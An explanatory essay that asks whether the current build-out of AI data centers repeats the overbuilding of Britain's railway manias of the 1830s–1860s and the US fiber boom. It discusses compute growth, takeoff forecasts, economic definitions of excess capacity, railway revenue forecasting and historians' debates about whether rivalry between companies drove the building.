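# Railway Manias and the Fiber Boom as Precedents for Overbuilding AI Compute

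## What counts as overbuilding, and why ask it of AI compute?

Several booms in new infrastructure since the early nineteenth century have followed much the same course. A new technology works, companies borrow heavily to build networks for it, the networks turn out larger than paying customers will support, and many of the builders fail. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) cites the well-known case of American railroads, which sold bonds to pay for new lines until investors would buy no more. Many railroads went bankrupt, and the financial panic of 1873 followed. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025), telecom companies spent over $100 billion laying optical fiber across the United States between 1998 and 2000, and telecom then became the hardest-hit sector of the dot-com bust.

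Companies are now building AI data centers fast enough to invite comparison with the railway and fiber booms. Klein (2026) calculates in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data center shells reached 2.5% of national output in the third quarter of 2026, about double its long-run share. Are AI companies overbuilding as the railway and fiber companies did, and is rivalry between them the reason? The answer matters to investors. It also matters to anyone forecasting AI, because the pace of AI progress depends partly on how fast companies keep building data centers.

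### Compute, capital spending and takeoff

Compute is computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centers. AI developers use it to test research ideas, to train models (fitting them to data through a long calculation) and to run the finished models for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew roughly 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. About half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to running models and the rest to research and training.

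Capital spending is money a company puts into long-lived assets such as track, cable, buildings and chips. The company pays upfront and recovers the money, if at all, over years of sales, so all capital spending depends on a guess about demand years ahead.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from speeding up AI research to far exceeding human ability. Researchers disagree about when it will come and how long it will last, and they measure it in different ways. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, counted the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, and his simulations gave a median of about three years. The dates in that model are old now, but its bookkeeping is still useful. For the largest training run,

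effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

Software here means the quality of the algorithms, since better algorithms can get the same result with fewer chips. Suppose that in one year better algorithms triple what each calculation achieves, cheaper chips provide 40% more calculations per dollar, and spending doubles. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 8.4, or 4.2 if spending stays flat. A bust that stops the growth in spending removes one of these three sources of growth and leaves the other two, at least at first.

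The other two may not stay constant, though. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments use compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how this dependence affects the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. In the model, the horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better algorithms. The growth rate of A eventually becomes a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute rise together, the horizon's growth rate is also a fixed multiple of compute's, so halving compute's growth rate halves the horizon's. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. With compute growing half as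 fast, the model implies a doubling about every fourteen months.

That result depends on an assumption, which Whitfill and colleagues state openly, that compute limits algorithmic progress and research labor does not. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems take over the research and keep improving their successors without more chips. How much compute growth matters to takeoff depends largely on whether that can happen. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) leaves the question open. It treats compute as the most notable input to AI progress, and one whose growth may slow as companies reach limits on investment, energy and chip production. Yet in most of its simulations, more of the progress comes from software. Once AI has fully automated AI research, the simulated outcomes range from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until more compute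 arrives. A bust would delay a takeoff that stalls in this way. It would matter much less to the fastest takeoffs, unless it came before AI could do the research.

### Three meanings of overbuilding

"Overbuilt" can mean different things. Capacity is *idle* when it is finished but unused. It is *privately excessive* when its revenue never repays its builders, whether or not anyone uses it. It is *socially excessive* when it exceeds the amount that would maximise total benefit minus total cost, counting both customers and owners.

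Imagine a railway line that costs £1 million to build and nothing to run, and can carry 100,000 passengers before it wears out. The keenest passenger would pay £14 for the trip, the hundred-thousandth would pay £8, and the rest fall evenly in between, so the average is £11. The company must charge everyone the same fare, and it earns the most at £8, because a higher fare would lose more from empty seats than it would gain from filled ones. Every train runs full, but the company takes only £800,000, so its owners lose £200,000. Yet the trips are worth £1.1 million to the passengers, which is £100,000 more than the line cost, so the public as a whole is better off for having it.

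If the line instead cost £1.2 million and nothing else changed, the trains would still run full. But the line would also be socially excessive, because it would use £1.2 million of labor and materials to provide £1.1 million worth of travel.

Idle capacity can also be sensible. A company that expects traffic to double may lay two tracks at once and leave one unused for a few years if adding the second later would cost more.

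The history also shows the difference between losing money and wasting resources. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* recounts that after the panic of 1873, railroad ownership became far more concentrated, and J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganised bankrupt railroads into the Southern Railway. The track stayed in place under new owners. EconoFact makes a related distinction between two ways a technology boom can end. With "dashed expectations", the technology does less for the economy than people hoped, at least for some years. In a "profitability bust", the gains are real, but companies fail to capture enough of them to pay for what they built.

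In November 2026, Thoelcke (2026) reported in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that Wall Street analysts were trimming their forecasts of the AI buildout while the companies renting out AI chips had customers lined up for years. Both can be true because a full data center is good evidence against idle capacity but rather weak evidence that the rent will cover the cost of the chips.

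### Building more than a monopolist would

Rivals usually build more capacity between them than a single company would. That alone is not overbuilding, because a monopolist builds too little in order to keep prices high.

In a market where price = 100 − quantity and each unit of capacity costs 20, with no other costs, a monopolist that builds Q units earns a profit of (100 − Q − 20) × Q, which is largest at Q = 40. Two rivals, each choosing its best capacity given what the other builds, end up with 26.7 units each, or 53.3 in total. The efficient amount is 80, where the last unit is worth what it costs.

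| Who builds | Capacity | Price | Companies' profit | Customers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |
| Two rivals | 53.3 | 46.7 | 1,422 | 1,422 | 2,844 |
| Efficient amount | 80 | 20 | 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |

The second company raises total capacity a third above the monopolist's, and the total gain goes up. More rivals bring capacity closer to 80 without ever reaching it; ten companies would build 72.7. Simple rivalry therefore cannot produce social excess here, so any excess must have another cause.

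Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, show what that might be. They add a fixed set-up cost, which every company must pay before it can sell anything. If that cost is 600, a second company that would earn 711 before paying it still makes 111, so it enters. Customers gain 622 from the lower price, but the first company loses 889. The combined gain to customers and both companies is 444 before the second company's set-up cost, so the public ends up about 156 worse off once that cost is included. Half of the second company's sales replace sales the first company used to make, which Mankiw and Whinston call business stealing. The public would have been better off without the second company, even though its capacity is fully used and repays its owners.

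Any estimate of overbuilding therefore needs a stated benchmark. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, puts AI investment at around 1.5 times the efficient level, which is the 80 in this example. That is a much stronger claim than saying that rivals build 1.5 times what a monopolist would.

### The chain of claims

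A forecast about AI based on the railways depends on five successive claims: rivalry leads to more building, building exceeds paying demand, investors and lenders pull back, capacity grows more slowly, and AI progress slows with it. Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

The claim about rivalry has some support from how companies describe their choices, and more from their incentives. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes risks on both sides, since a company that builds too much may have more capacity than demand, while other planning mistakes could drive away users and let competitors gain ground. BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) suggests that the investment race may come partly from a belief that a few companies with superior technology will end up with most of the market. But a company that expects enormous demand would build a great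 deal even without competitors. Accounts of the precedents also differ on motive. EconoFact writes of entrepreneurs trying to be first to build capacity and capture markets, whereas IEEE ComSoc attributes the fiber spending to a belief that internet traffic would explode. Both motives may be present in a single boom, but the distinction matters because better information would correct a bad forecast, while a race can continue even when everyone in it knows that most will lose.

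Companies can race to build data centers without building more than demand requires. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. If that lasts, the competing companies could fill their data centers and make good profits. But even with a shortage, they would lose money if prices were too low to cover the cost of the chips.

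The 2026 evidence is most mixed on finance. The largest hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers, are committing money faster than their earnings and free cash flow grow, according to BIS, and some are borrowing to cover it. Global AI debt issuance then fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, a possible sign that lenders were pulling back, according to figures in Parekh (2026), *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*. But JPMorgan expects AI giants to sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, as reported by Wen (2026) in *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*. The writer Benjamin Todd points out that AI stocks could crash without investment falling much, since the hyperscalers' revenues tend not to swing with the business cycle, though he finds this less plausible now that debt pays for more of the building.

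Growth in capacity, however, can slow without a crash. The same JPMorgan forecast has quarterly spending close to flat by early 2028. Flat spending still adds chips every year, but the percentage growth drops quickly. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a stock of 100 becomes 330 in a year, an addition of 230. If the next year also adds 230, the stock grows only 1.7 times, and the year after that 1.4 times. Better chips would soften the slowdown, as the same money buys more computation each year. Todd notes that past investment has "baked in" much of the coming growth, so a cut in spending might take a couple of years to affect it, and by then further advances might have drawn investors back.

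One of Todd's readers argued that a bust would hurt AI more than the dot-com bust hurt the internet, because AI advances through exponential growth in compute and algorithms, which requires exponential growth in funding and in people joining the field. But the leading labs use less than half of the world's AI compute, so they could keep growing for a few years by taking a larger share, even if the total grew slowly. Epoch AI expects this room to expand to shrink, after which the labs' growth would depend more directly on how many chips the world makes. By then, AI systems may be doing enough of the research to keep algorithms improving on existing chips.

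## What happened in Britain's railway manias?

Britain's first modern passenger railway, the Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. The country then had three bursts of railway investment, in the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s, that historians call manias. The 1840s mania is the most famous, and many of its investors lost heavily. But the smaller 1830s boom had eventually paid off, and much of what people believed about railways in 1845 came from that experience.

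### The boom of the 1830s

At the height of the 1830s boom, British investors promised more than 8% of a year's national output to new railways, with only a couple of successful lines to judge by (Odlyzko 2010, *This time is different*). Share prices soon collapsed, and the railways eventually cost about twice their engineers' estimates. Yet the heaviest spending came in 1838 and 1839, after the excitement had faded, and investors kept putting in large sums during a financial crisis and a depression.

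Investors kept paying partly because they had committed to it when they bought their shares. Railway shares were partly paid, so a buyer put down a small deposit and promised the rest, which the company collected in instalments, known as calls, during construction. The London and South Western Railway, for example, took a £2 deposit on each £50 share. By June 1835 its shareholders had paid in £10 a share, and the shares were selling for £5.50. By the end of 1843, someone who had started with one share, met every call and bought their proportional allotment of each new issue had paid £95.50 and owned shares worth £172. In late 1844 dividends were 9.7% a year on the £95.50 paid in, while government bonds paid about 3%.

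That railway did better than most. By January 1840, shareholders had paid £18.0 million for shares in a large group of the principal railways, excluding three well-established ones, and those shares were worth £14.9 million. Some owners were paying others to take their shares so that they could escape future calls for money. As conditions improved, average dividends on the lines of the 1830s rose to 4.3% of the money paid in by early 1843 and 7.3% by July 1847. Promoters had promised 10–15%, so this was a modest success after a long wait. Still, by 1845 the people who had ignored the skeptics seemed to have been right.

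### How a line came to be built

In the 1840s, promoters started a railway by choosing a route, gathering a committee of respectable names and advertising for subscribers. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) describes how the shares were then allotted and traded. Applicants gave a reference, and those who received shares paid a deposit of 10%. In return they got scrip, a certificate that entitled its holder to shares if Parliament approved the line. The law did not recognise trading in scrip, but an active market grew up. Subscribers who sold their scrip remained liable for the company's debts until Parliament approved the company.

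Railway promoters needed an act of Parliament because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. By 30 November, they had to submit detailed plans and a contract committing subscribers to provide three-quarters of the capital. Committees of both Houses heard evidence for and against the line in the following session, usually from about February to the summer. If Parliament passed the act, the company began calling on shareholders to pay in capital. Construction typically started about a year later and took several years, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, Odlyzko's (2010) study of the 1840s mania.

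Partly paid shares magnified gains and losses. A subscriber might pay a £5 deposit on a £50 share. If investors then expected the share to be worth £55 once fully paid, the partly paid share would be worth £10, so a 10% rise in the railway's value would double the subscriber's money. If they expected it to be worth only £40, the partly paid share would have negative value, because its holder would still owe £45. Gains came quickly during the mania. One investment guide of the time told readers to expect a 100% profit on the first day of trading, and Campbell and Turner find that early subscribers made most of the money.

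The system also let people commit to an investment before paying most of the money. An investor could buy a railway share in 1845 by paying a tenth of its price and might have to pay the rest in 1847 or 1848.

### The mania of the 1840s

In 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, and many informed people thought the network was nearly complete. Good harvests, low interest rates and rising railway dividends followed. Landowners, who had often fought the early lines, had learned that a railway raised the value of their land.

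The government briefly tried to plan the expansion. A Railway Board examined the schemes proposed in 1844 and wanted Parliament to ration them to create one integrated network. Parliament went against about a third of the Board's recommendations, and the Board ended in July 1845, according to Campbell and Turner's *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (2015). That autumn *The Times* listed 1,263 new railway projects that would together have needed £563 million, while all the lines then running had raised only £71 million.

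The table shows the mileage Parliament authorised, according to Odlyzko, alongside the main financial events. The shares of national output are estimates that Campbell and Turner cite.

| Year | Miles authorised | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | The economy recovers from a depression |
| 1844 | 805 | Promotion spreads, mostly from provincial towns |
| 1845 | 2,700 | Share prices peak in August |
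| 1846 | 4,538 | Construction reaches 5.7% of national output |
| 1847 | 1,354 | Construction peaks at 6.7% of output; banking panic in the autumn |
| 1848 | 371 | Construction falls to 4.7% of output |
| 1850 | 8 | Share prices reach their low in April, 66% below the peak |

Railway spending kept rising for two years after share prices began to fall. It peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, close to the national government's whole budget of about £50 million. The panic of that autumn threatened the entire banking system but hardly slowed railway construction, because shareholders still owed instalments on their shares and companies with half-built lines preferred a small return to none. Even in 1850, companies spent more than they had in any year before 1845. By the end of 1850, about half of the 8,000 miles that Parliament had authorised between 1844 and 1846 were open.

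Dividends held up until the new lines opened. As a percentage of par value, the capital that investors had paid in, they rose from 4.7% in 1843 to 7.0% in 1847, then fell to 2.7% by the end of 1850. Charlotte Brontë's shares in the York and North Midland Railway, which had cost £50 each when new and had once traded at £120, were worth £20 by late 1849. Trains ran on the new lines, but much of this capacity looked excessive from the investors' point of view.

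Odlyzko estimates that construction cost about 50% more than planned, running costs took about 50% of revenue instead of 40%, and revenue came in 30–40% below forecast. For every £100 of construction, promoters of the lines authorised in 1845 forecast £11.40 a year in revenue and £7 in profit after running costs. If revenue were 35% lower, running costs took half of it, and construction cost £150 instead of £100, the annual profit would be £3.70, or about 2.5% of the construction cost.

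On these figures, the cost overruns alone would have reduced the return from 7% to 4.7%, and the missing revenue alone to 4.5%, so the two did about equal damage. Odlyzko nevertheless treats demand as the key failure, with good reason. In the 1830s costs had overrun by even more, roughly doubling, but investors still profited because the revenue arrived. The forecasts of the 1840s also left less room for error, because they promised a return of 7%, while the earlier promoters had promised 10–15%.

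### The traffic takers

The revenue forecasts came from a small profession called traffic takers, which existed for only about a dozen years. Promoters hired them to prove to Parliament that a line would have enough business, and opponents hired others to dispute the claim. Their method dates from the hearings on the London and Birmingham Railway in 1832.

To forecast a railway's revenue, a traffic taker posted observers along the existing roads, usually for two weeks, day and night. They counted the stagecoaches, allowing ten passengers for a coach with four horses and eight for one with two. The traffic taker then doubled the number of passengers, on the theory that a railway would attract people who did not travel by coach, and multiplied by the expected length of the trip and a fare of about two old pence a mile. For example, if 20 four-horse coaches used a road each day, they would carry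 200 people, so the forecast for the railway would be 400. If each went 30 miles, the line would take £100 a day. The forecast also included goods already moving by road, at the railway's lower prices and usually with no allowance for growth.

The assumption that a railway would double coach traffic rested on little evidence. Between Liverpool and Manchester, daily passengers had risen from about 450 by coach to as many as 1,200 by rail. From this one case, the secretary of the London and Birmingham Railway presumed that his own line would attract at least twice the coach traffic, and he obtained his act of Parliament. Later promoters cited the precedent.

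Even so, the forecasts of the 1830s proved fairly accurate. On six lines that the historian M. C. Reed studied, revenue in 1843 was 80% of what traffic takers had predicted in 1836, and Odlyzko estimates that growth had brought it to within 5 or 10% of the forecast by 1845. He attributes this accuracy to luck, because several errors offset one another. In the first half of 1843, the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway carried 50% more passengers than forecast, but they paid 35% less per mile and made trips 20% shorter. Multiplied together, those figures imply passenger revenue about a fifth below the forecast. By 1844–45, growth had brought the line's total revenue to within 7% of its forecast.

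Each traffic taker also assessed one line as if nobody would build the others, an omission that mattered little in the 1830s but a great deal in the 1840s. If 100 people a day travelled by coach between two towns, and three proposed railways could each carry them part of the way, all three traffic takers would count the same 100 people and double the figure. Their forecasts would total 600 passengers a day, when doubling the actual traffic gives only 200. Members of Parliament asked traffic takers whether they had allowed for other proposals, and the usual answer was no, but the committees had no way to correct the forecasts for the overlap. The overlap did little harm in the 1830s because the new lines were mostly far enough apart and most people's journeys were short enough.

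The promoters of the York and North Midland's branch to Harrogate expected it to take £20,000 a year, but it took £10,557. The shareholders who investigated the company's finances blamed the overlap with other routes, since three lines now ran to the town. They also found that the company's lines authorised before 1845 were earning 7.65%, those authorised in 1845 4.15%, and those authorised in 1846 0.07%.

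The overall forecasting error is harder to measure because mergers and muddled accounts make it difficult to compare individual lines with their promises, so Odlyzko works from national totals. He estimates that the lines built by 1850 earned about a third less than traffic takers would have predicted. That is worse than the one-fifth shortfall of Reed's six lines in 1843, though not dramatically, and by 1857 many lines had exceeded their forecasts. The traffic takers' record looks much worse if it includes the railways that companies never built. The forecasts implied total railway revenue of at least £25 million in 1850 if all 8,000 miles had opened. Actual revenue was about £13 million, and Odlyzko doubts that the extra lines would have raised it even to £18 million.

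### What investors could have known

Odlyzko thinks that by the middle of 1846, simple arithmetic could have shown people with certainty that the railways would not earn the returns many investors hoped for. The lines already running had cost £71 million, others under construction had authority to raise £51 million in shares, and Parliament authorised another £95 million in that year's session, for a total of £217 million. Many investors hoped for dividends of 10%, or about £22 million a year. If running costs took 40% of revenue, the railways would need revenue of £36 million a year to pay those dividends, six times their 1845 revenue. Even a 7% return would have required £25 million, and their revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

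Odlyzko's own estimate of the revenue investors implicitly expected is higher still, at £60 million. He bases it on his inference that they expected the network to grow to around 20,000 miles by about 1850, at a cost of £400 million. That inference is open to question, but his argument holds without it.

Investors had other warnings in 1846. In August, the chairman of the London and North Western Railway told shareholders that he personally doubted the company could keep up its dividend. Its shares fell about 5% within days, and a railway newspaper saw no reasonable cause for the drop. In October, the science writer Dionysius Lardner published a survey showing that most passengers made short trips, which undercut the many schemes for direct lines between distant cities.

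Investors discounted such warnings because they believed railway traffic always exceeded the forecasts. This was true of passenger numbers, which railway companies liked to quote, but generally not of revenue. Lardner himself had helped spread the belief by telling a scientific meeting in 1836 that a railway quadrupled the number of travellers. A forecast that only doubled them looked cautious by comparison, so investors took the traffic takers' 7% as a minimum. To save time, Parliament stopped requiring traffic evidence in 1846, and by the next session the traffic takers' profession had disappeared.

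The mania's best-known critics did not raise the question of demand either. *The Times* and *The Economist* worried about where the money to build the lines would come from. James Morrison, a wealthy member of Parliament, worried that railways would make too much profit, which gave investors who believed him a reason to buy shares.

The dates weaken Odlyzko's argument somewhat. Share prices peaked in August 1845, and the rush of new schemes ended that November. Most subscribers had already signed by the time the calculation gave a certain answer. He suggests the trouble was arguably visible by mid-1845, but concedes that the evidence was less conclusive then. His better evidence is that prices did not reach bottom until late 1849 or 1850. If investors had understood the position in 1846, their selling should have pushed prices down much sooner. Campbell and Turner attribute the same slide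 to investors steadily revising their expectations as the new lines opened and competition grew. Fresh bad news, including the panic of 1847 and the exposure of false accounts in 1849, must also explain part of it.

### Who the investors were

The traditional story is that the mania drew in clergymen, widows and clerks who knew nothing about business, and that railway insiders took their money. Campbell and Turner tested this against two lists that Parliament printed. One covers everybody who subscribed to any of 209 railways in the run-up to the mania, and the other covers those who put £2,000 or more into any of 556 railways near its peak.

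Merchants supplied 30.7% of the capital, and gentlemen, military officers and nobles, many of whom had some experience of managing money, supplied 34.3%. Women and clergymen supplied 1.2%, and working-class subscribers about 0.1%. In Scotland, where a list of all bank shareholders survives, at least 31% of railway subscribers already owned bank shares, and they supplied 44% of the Scottish capital. Directors of established railways contributed 15.3% of all the capital. Members of the committees promoting new lines also invested heavily, and their investments did no better than other people's, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that promoters were swindling other investors.

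The lists record who first signed up, not who held the shares when prices fell, and the second list leaves out small subscribers. Campbell and Turner therefore looked at the Great Western Railway, whose shareholder lists survive for 1843, 1845 and 1848. There, women and inexperienced investors were more likely to have bought in before the fall, and merchants were more likely to have sold in time. Some of the losses probably passed from experienced investors to inexperienced ones, though the losers included every type of investor.

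This is strong evidence against the idea that foolish outsiders caused the mania. It is weaker evidence against Odlyzko's version of mass delusion, in which Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill made the same mistake as everyone else. Experienced people can all be wrong together, especially when the previous boom seems to have proved the optimists right. But Odlyzko still has to explain why so many merchants, with large sums of their own at stake, failed to do a simple calculation.

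Campbell and Turner suggest that investors, without being deluded, may have hoped to sell before the calls on their shares fell due, or had few other places to put their savings. They also suggest that Parliament was at fault for not rationing the schemes. If so, a merchant could have judged a line sensibly on its own and still lost money because Parliament then approved several others nearby. Individual forecasts would be less to blame than the fact that nobody was responsible for adding them up.

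### Hidden borrowing in the 1860s

After the 1840s, towns still wanted railways, but few people wanted to own ordinary railway shares. These paid an average dividend of 1.83% in 1850 and 3.06% in 1858, about the same as government bonds or less (Odlyzko, 2024, *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*). But investors would buy railway bonds and preference shares, whose owners are paid before ordinary shareholders. These paid an average of 4.63% in 1858, with almost no defaults. They were safe because Parliament limited how much a railway could borrow, so that ordinary shareholders would absorb any losses first.

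Promoters therefore needed to raise money through securities that investors trusted, while getting round the limits that made them trustworthy. Building contractors, lawyers and financiers found ways to do this. On "contractors' lines", the firm that built the railway was also said to arrange its promotion and finance. Opaque accounts hid much of the borrowing, and official statistics missed some of it. Even the official figures show a shift away from ordinary shares, which made up only £29 million of the about £107 million in capital that British railways added between 1860 and 1865. As the proportion of ordinary shares fell, people who thought they were buying something safe had less protection against losses.

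Investment in the 1860s mania was about as large as in the 1840s, though smaller relative to the economy. The network grew from roughly 10,000 miles in 1860 to 15,000 in 1870, largely with money raised between 1862 and 1866. Interest rates rose several times to levels that hurt ordinary businesses, but the railway boom continued. In May 1866 the London finance house Overend, Gurney collapsed, and the government suspended the gold standard to contain the panic. Railway shares fell steeply again in early 1867, when investors realised that many of the major companies had been hiding how weak their finances were. Industry leaders asked the government for help, and this time it refused.

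## Did rivalry between companies cause the excess railway building?

Companies that already ran railways did most of the building in Britain's mania of the 1840s. Between 1843 and 1850 their combined mileage more than doubled, while their average return on capital fell from 4.7% to 3.3%. Each company may have had to build to keep competitors from taking its customers, or the directors may have made a costly mistake and used competition as an excuse. Timetables, accounts and parliamentary records survive in enough detail to test these explanations, but not to settle the question.

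### Rebuilding the network from timetables

Campbell and Turner measured competition by whether a passenger could have taken another route. They used *Bradshaw's Guide*, the national timetable, to record which stations were directly linked in 1843 and 1850 and how far apart they were. Where the guide gave only a travel time, they estimated the distance by assuming a speed of 20 miles an hour; assuming 15 or 25 made little difference. They then computed the shortest route between every pair of stations. The network had 353 stations in 1843 and 1,480 in 1850.

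Next they deleted the track between one pair of neighbouring stations at a time and searched again. A stretch had a monopoly on any journey that became impossible without it. For journeys that were still possible, they used the extra distance to judge how good the alternative was. In 1843, for example, deleting the short stretch between Blisworth and Roade would have cut London, Brighton, Bristol and Southampton off from Birmingham, Derby, Liverpool, Manchester and York. Deleting the stretch between Sawley and Long Eaton Junction, near Derby, would have lengthened the affected journeys by about 20 miles, or 8.5%.

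| Measure | 1843 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches of track with no substitute | 67% | 29% |
| Typical detour where a substitute existed | 22% | 6% |
| Typical detour on trips under 10 miles | 1,765% | 959% |
| Typical detour on trips of 100–150 miles | 25% | 11% |
| Established companies' routes with no substitute of any kind | 72% | 32% |
| Established companies' routes with no substitute owned by another company | 85% | 66% |

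The last two rows separate competition between companies from duplication within them. The established companies' monopoly routes fell by 40 percentage points if any alternative line counts, but by 19 if only other companies' lines do. So roughly half of the new duplication was inside a single company. Some of this came from mergers that put two competing lines under one owner, but companies also built second routes of their own.

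The measure probably overstates how much competition hurt. It gives every pair of stations the same weight, regardless of how many people travelled between them. Most pairs are far apart, but passengers mostly made short trips. On trips under ten miles, the best alternative route in 1850 was still more than ten times as long as the direct one, so the railways kept their monopoly over local traffic.

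Much of the new track also ran through places with fewer people. In the timetable data, the network grew by about 3,500 miles between 1843 and 1850, and about 70% of that was in districts that previously had no railway. (These data cover about 5,000 miles in 1850, while the official total of 6,308 miles includes Ireland.) In England and Wales, the typical newly served district had 73 people per square kilometre, compared with 114 in the typical district that already had trains in 1843. Some of the 70% may still have duplicated existing routes, because a line through newly served districts could give passengers a second route between two cities. Even so, building in sparsely populated areas was a large part of the problem.

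The companies' results reflect both causes. Established companies had 40% fewer residents per mile of track in 1850 than in 1843, their average fares were 15–25% lower, depending on the class of travel, and their revenue per mile had fallen by 29%. An 1844 act requiring at least one train a day at a penny a mile probably explains some of the fall in third-class fares.

### The line to Southampton

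In 1843 the London and South Western Railway owned the only line between London and Southampton, which was 80 miles long. By 1850 three neighbouring companies had built short links to it. A passenger could take the Great Western Railway for 56 miles to Basingstoke and use the London and South Western only for the last 32. The trip was about 10% longer, but a cheaper ticket could make up for that. The London and South Western would then carry the passenger 32 miles instead of 80 and lose 60% of its business from the trip.

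The Great Western had good reason to build its link. Even if few people lived along it, the link brought extra passengers onto a main line that the company had already paid for. The London and South Western's managers also had a reason to build, since any district they left without a railway could give a neighbouring company another route into their territory.

Campbell and Turner compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both act than if neither does. For example, two neighbouring railways might each earn £100,000 a year. Each could build a link that would lose £10,000 a year on its own traffic but take £20,000 a year from the other company.

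| | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not build** | A earns £100,000, B earns £100,000 | A earns £80,000, B earns £110,000 |
| **A builds** | A earns £110,000, B earns £80,000 | A earns £90,000, B earns £90,000 |

Each company earns £10,000 more by building, whatever the other does. So both build, and each ends up £10,000 a year poorer than if neither had. Better forecasts would not help, because both companies in this example already know what will happen.

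A merger would help, because a single owner of both railways would build neither link. Railways often merged in the 1840s. The London and North Western, formed by a merger of several large companies, had more paid-up capital by the end of 1850 than the Bank of England. But if two existing companies merged or agreed not to build, a third could still build, and in 1845 promoters were announcing new companies by the hundred.

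### What if the established companies had stayed put?

To see whether expansion protected the established companies, Campbell and Turner compared three scenarios for 1850 that have the same tracks but different owners. In the first, the companies of 1843 neither merge nor build, and competitors own all the newer lines. In the second, the 1843 companies merge as they really did but build nothing. The third is what actually happened, with the companies both merging and building. On average, the companies would have kept a monopoly over 46% of their routes by doing nothing and 55% by only merging, compared with the 66% they kept by doing both.

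New track protected some companies from competition much more than others. Eastern Counties had a monopoly over 93% of its routes in 1850, but the share would have been 34% if it had merged without building. For the London and South Western, the figures were 88% and 59%. The Edinburgh and Glasgow added 23 miles of track, but its share was 50% either way.

Companies with more to fear tended to build more, which fits the idea that they built out of fear. Across 25 companies, those whose share of monopoly routes was ten percentage points lower in the merger-only scenario built about 14 more miles on average, or 11 more after adjusting for company size and the population along their lines.

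The result is partly circular, though. The merger-only scenario treats every line a company built after 1843 as if a competitor owned it. If a company built a second route beside its own main line, that route counts as competition even if no competitor had ever thought of building there. Companies that built heavily near their own lines would therefore tend to look exposed, whatever their reasons for building.

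Campbell and Turner also compared large and small companies in 1850 to see whether expansion was profitable. Among the 17 companies with full-year profit figures, one with twice the mileage of another typically had a return on capital about 25% higher (for example, 3.75% instead of 3%). Revenue figures, which exist for 55 companies, help explain this advantage. The table shows the typical difference between a company and one half its size, based on their estimates.

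| Measure | Difference for a company twice the size |
|---|---|
| Fare per mile travelled | +3% |
| Length of the average trip | +26% |
| Passengers per resident of the districts served | +23% |
| Residents per mile of track | −17% |
| Miles of track per pound invested | −11% |
| Passenger revenue per pound invested | +18% |

The last row is the product of the others. Large companies served less populated areas and spent more per mile, but they kept passengers on their own trains for longer and carried more through passengers from elsewhere. Campbell and Turner conclude that the managers responded to the boom about as well as they could.

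That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The comparison covers different companies in a single year, so it cannot show what any of them gained by growing. Many of the biggest companies owned the best old main lines, which could keep a company's average return high even if every new branch lowered it. The York and North Midland, for instance, earned far more on its older lines than on the ones it added during the mania. The new lines might still have been worth building if they stopped the old ones from losing traffic, but comparing companies by size cannot show whether they did.

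The scenarios also make the strong assumption that somebody else would have built every line the established companies gave up. Parliament rejected about half of the bills its committees considered, and only about half of the mileage it authorised was open by the end of 1850, so the average proposal had perhaps a one in four chance of becoming a working railway by then. Suppose a defensive branch would lose £10,000 a year but keep out a competitor whose line would cost the company £20,000 a year. The branch is worth building only if the competitor would otherwise have a better than one in two chance of building. A proposal close to a busy main line may have had better odds than average, though, and directors in 1845 could not have known how many schemes would fail.

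### The case against the managers

In *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, McCartney (2024) rejects the defence of the managers. He argues that the established railways began the expansion in 1843–44, before the great rush of new companies. The new lines were unprofitable, and he calls the strategy a major managerial failure that was disastrous for shareholders in the long run, although the country gained a useful network.

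Campbell and Turner's own figures support his account of who built the railways. By 1850 the established companies had about 2,300 more miles than mergers alone would have given them, while new companies that were still independent had about 1,500 miles. Newcomers may have promoted some of the 2,300 miles and then sold them, but the established companies clearly took a large part in the building.

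McCartney points to rights issues to explain why shareholders supported new lines that lost money. In a rights issue, a company raises money by offering new shares to its existing shareholders first. Suppose a company offers its shareholders new £50 shares to pay for a branch, and investors expect those shares to be worth £60. The right to buy one is then worth £10. A shareholder could pay a small deposit, sell the new share and take the £10 years before the branch opened. If investors had understood that the branch would lose money, the price of the old shares should have fallen. But during the boom they expected new lines to earn as much as old ones, so announcing a line seemed to give shareholders a free gain. McCartney argues that shareholders' high returns depended on these issues, and that the returns also help to explain why investors were so eager to back the new companies.

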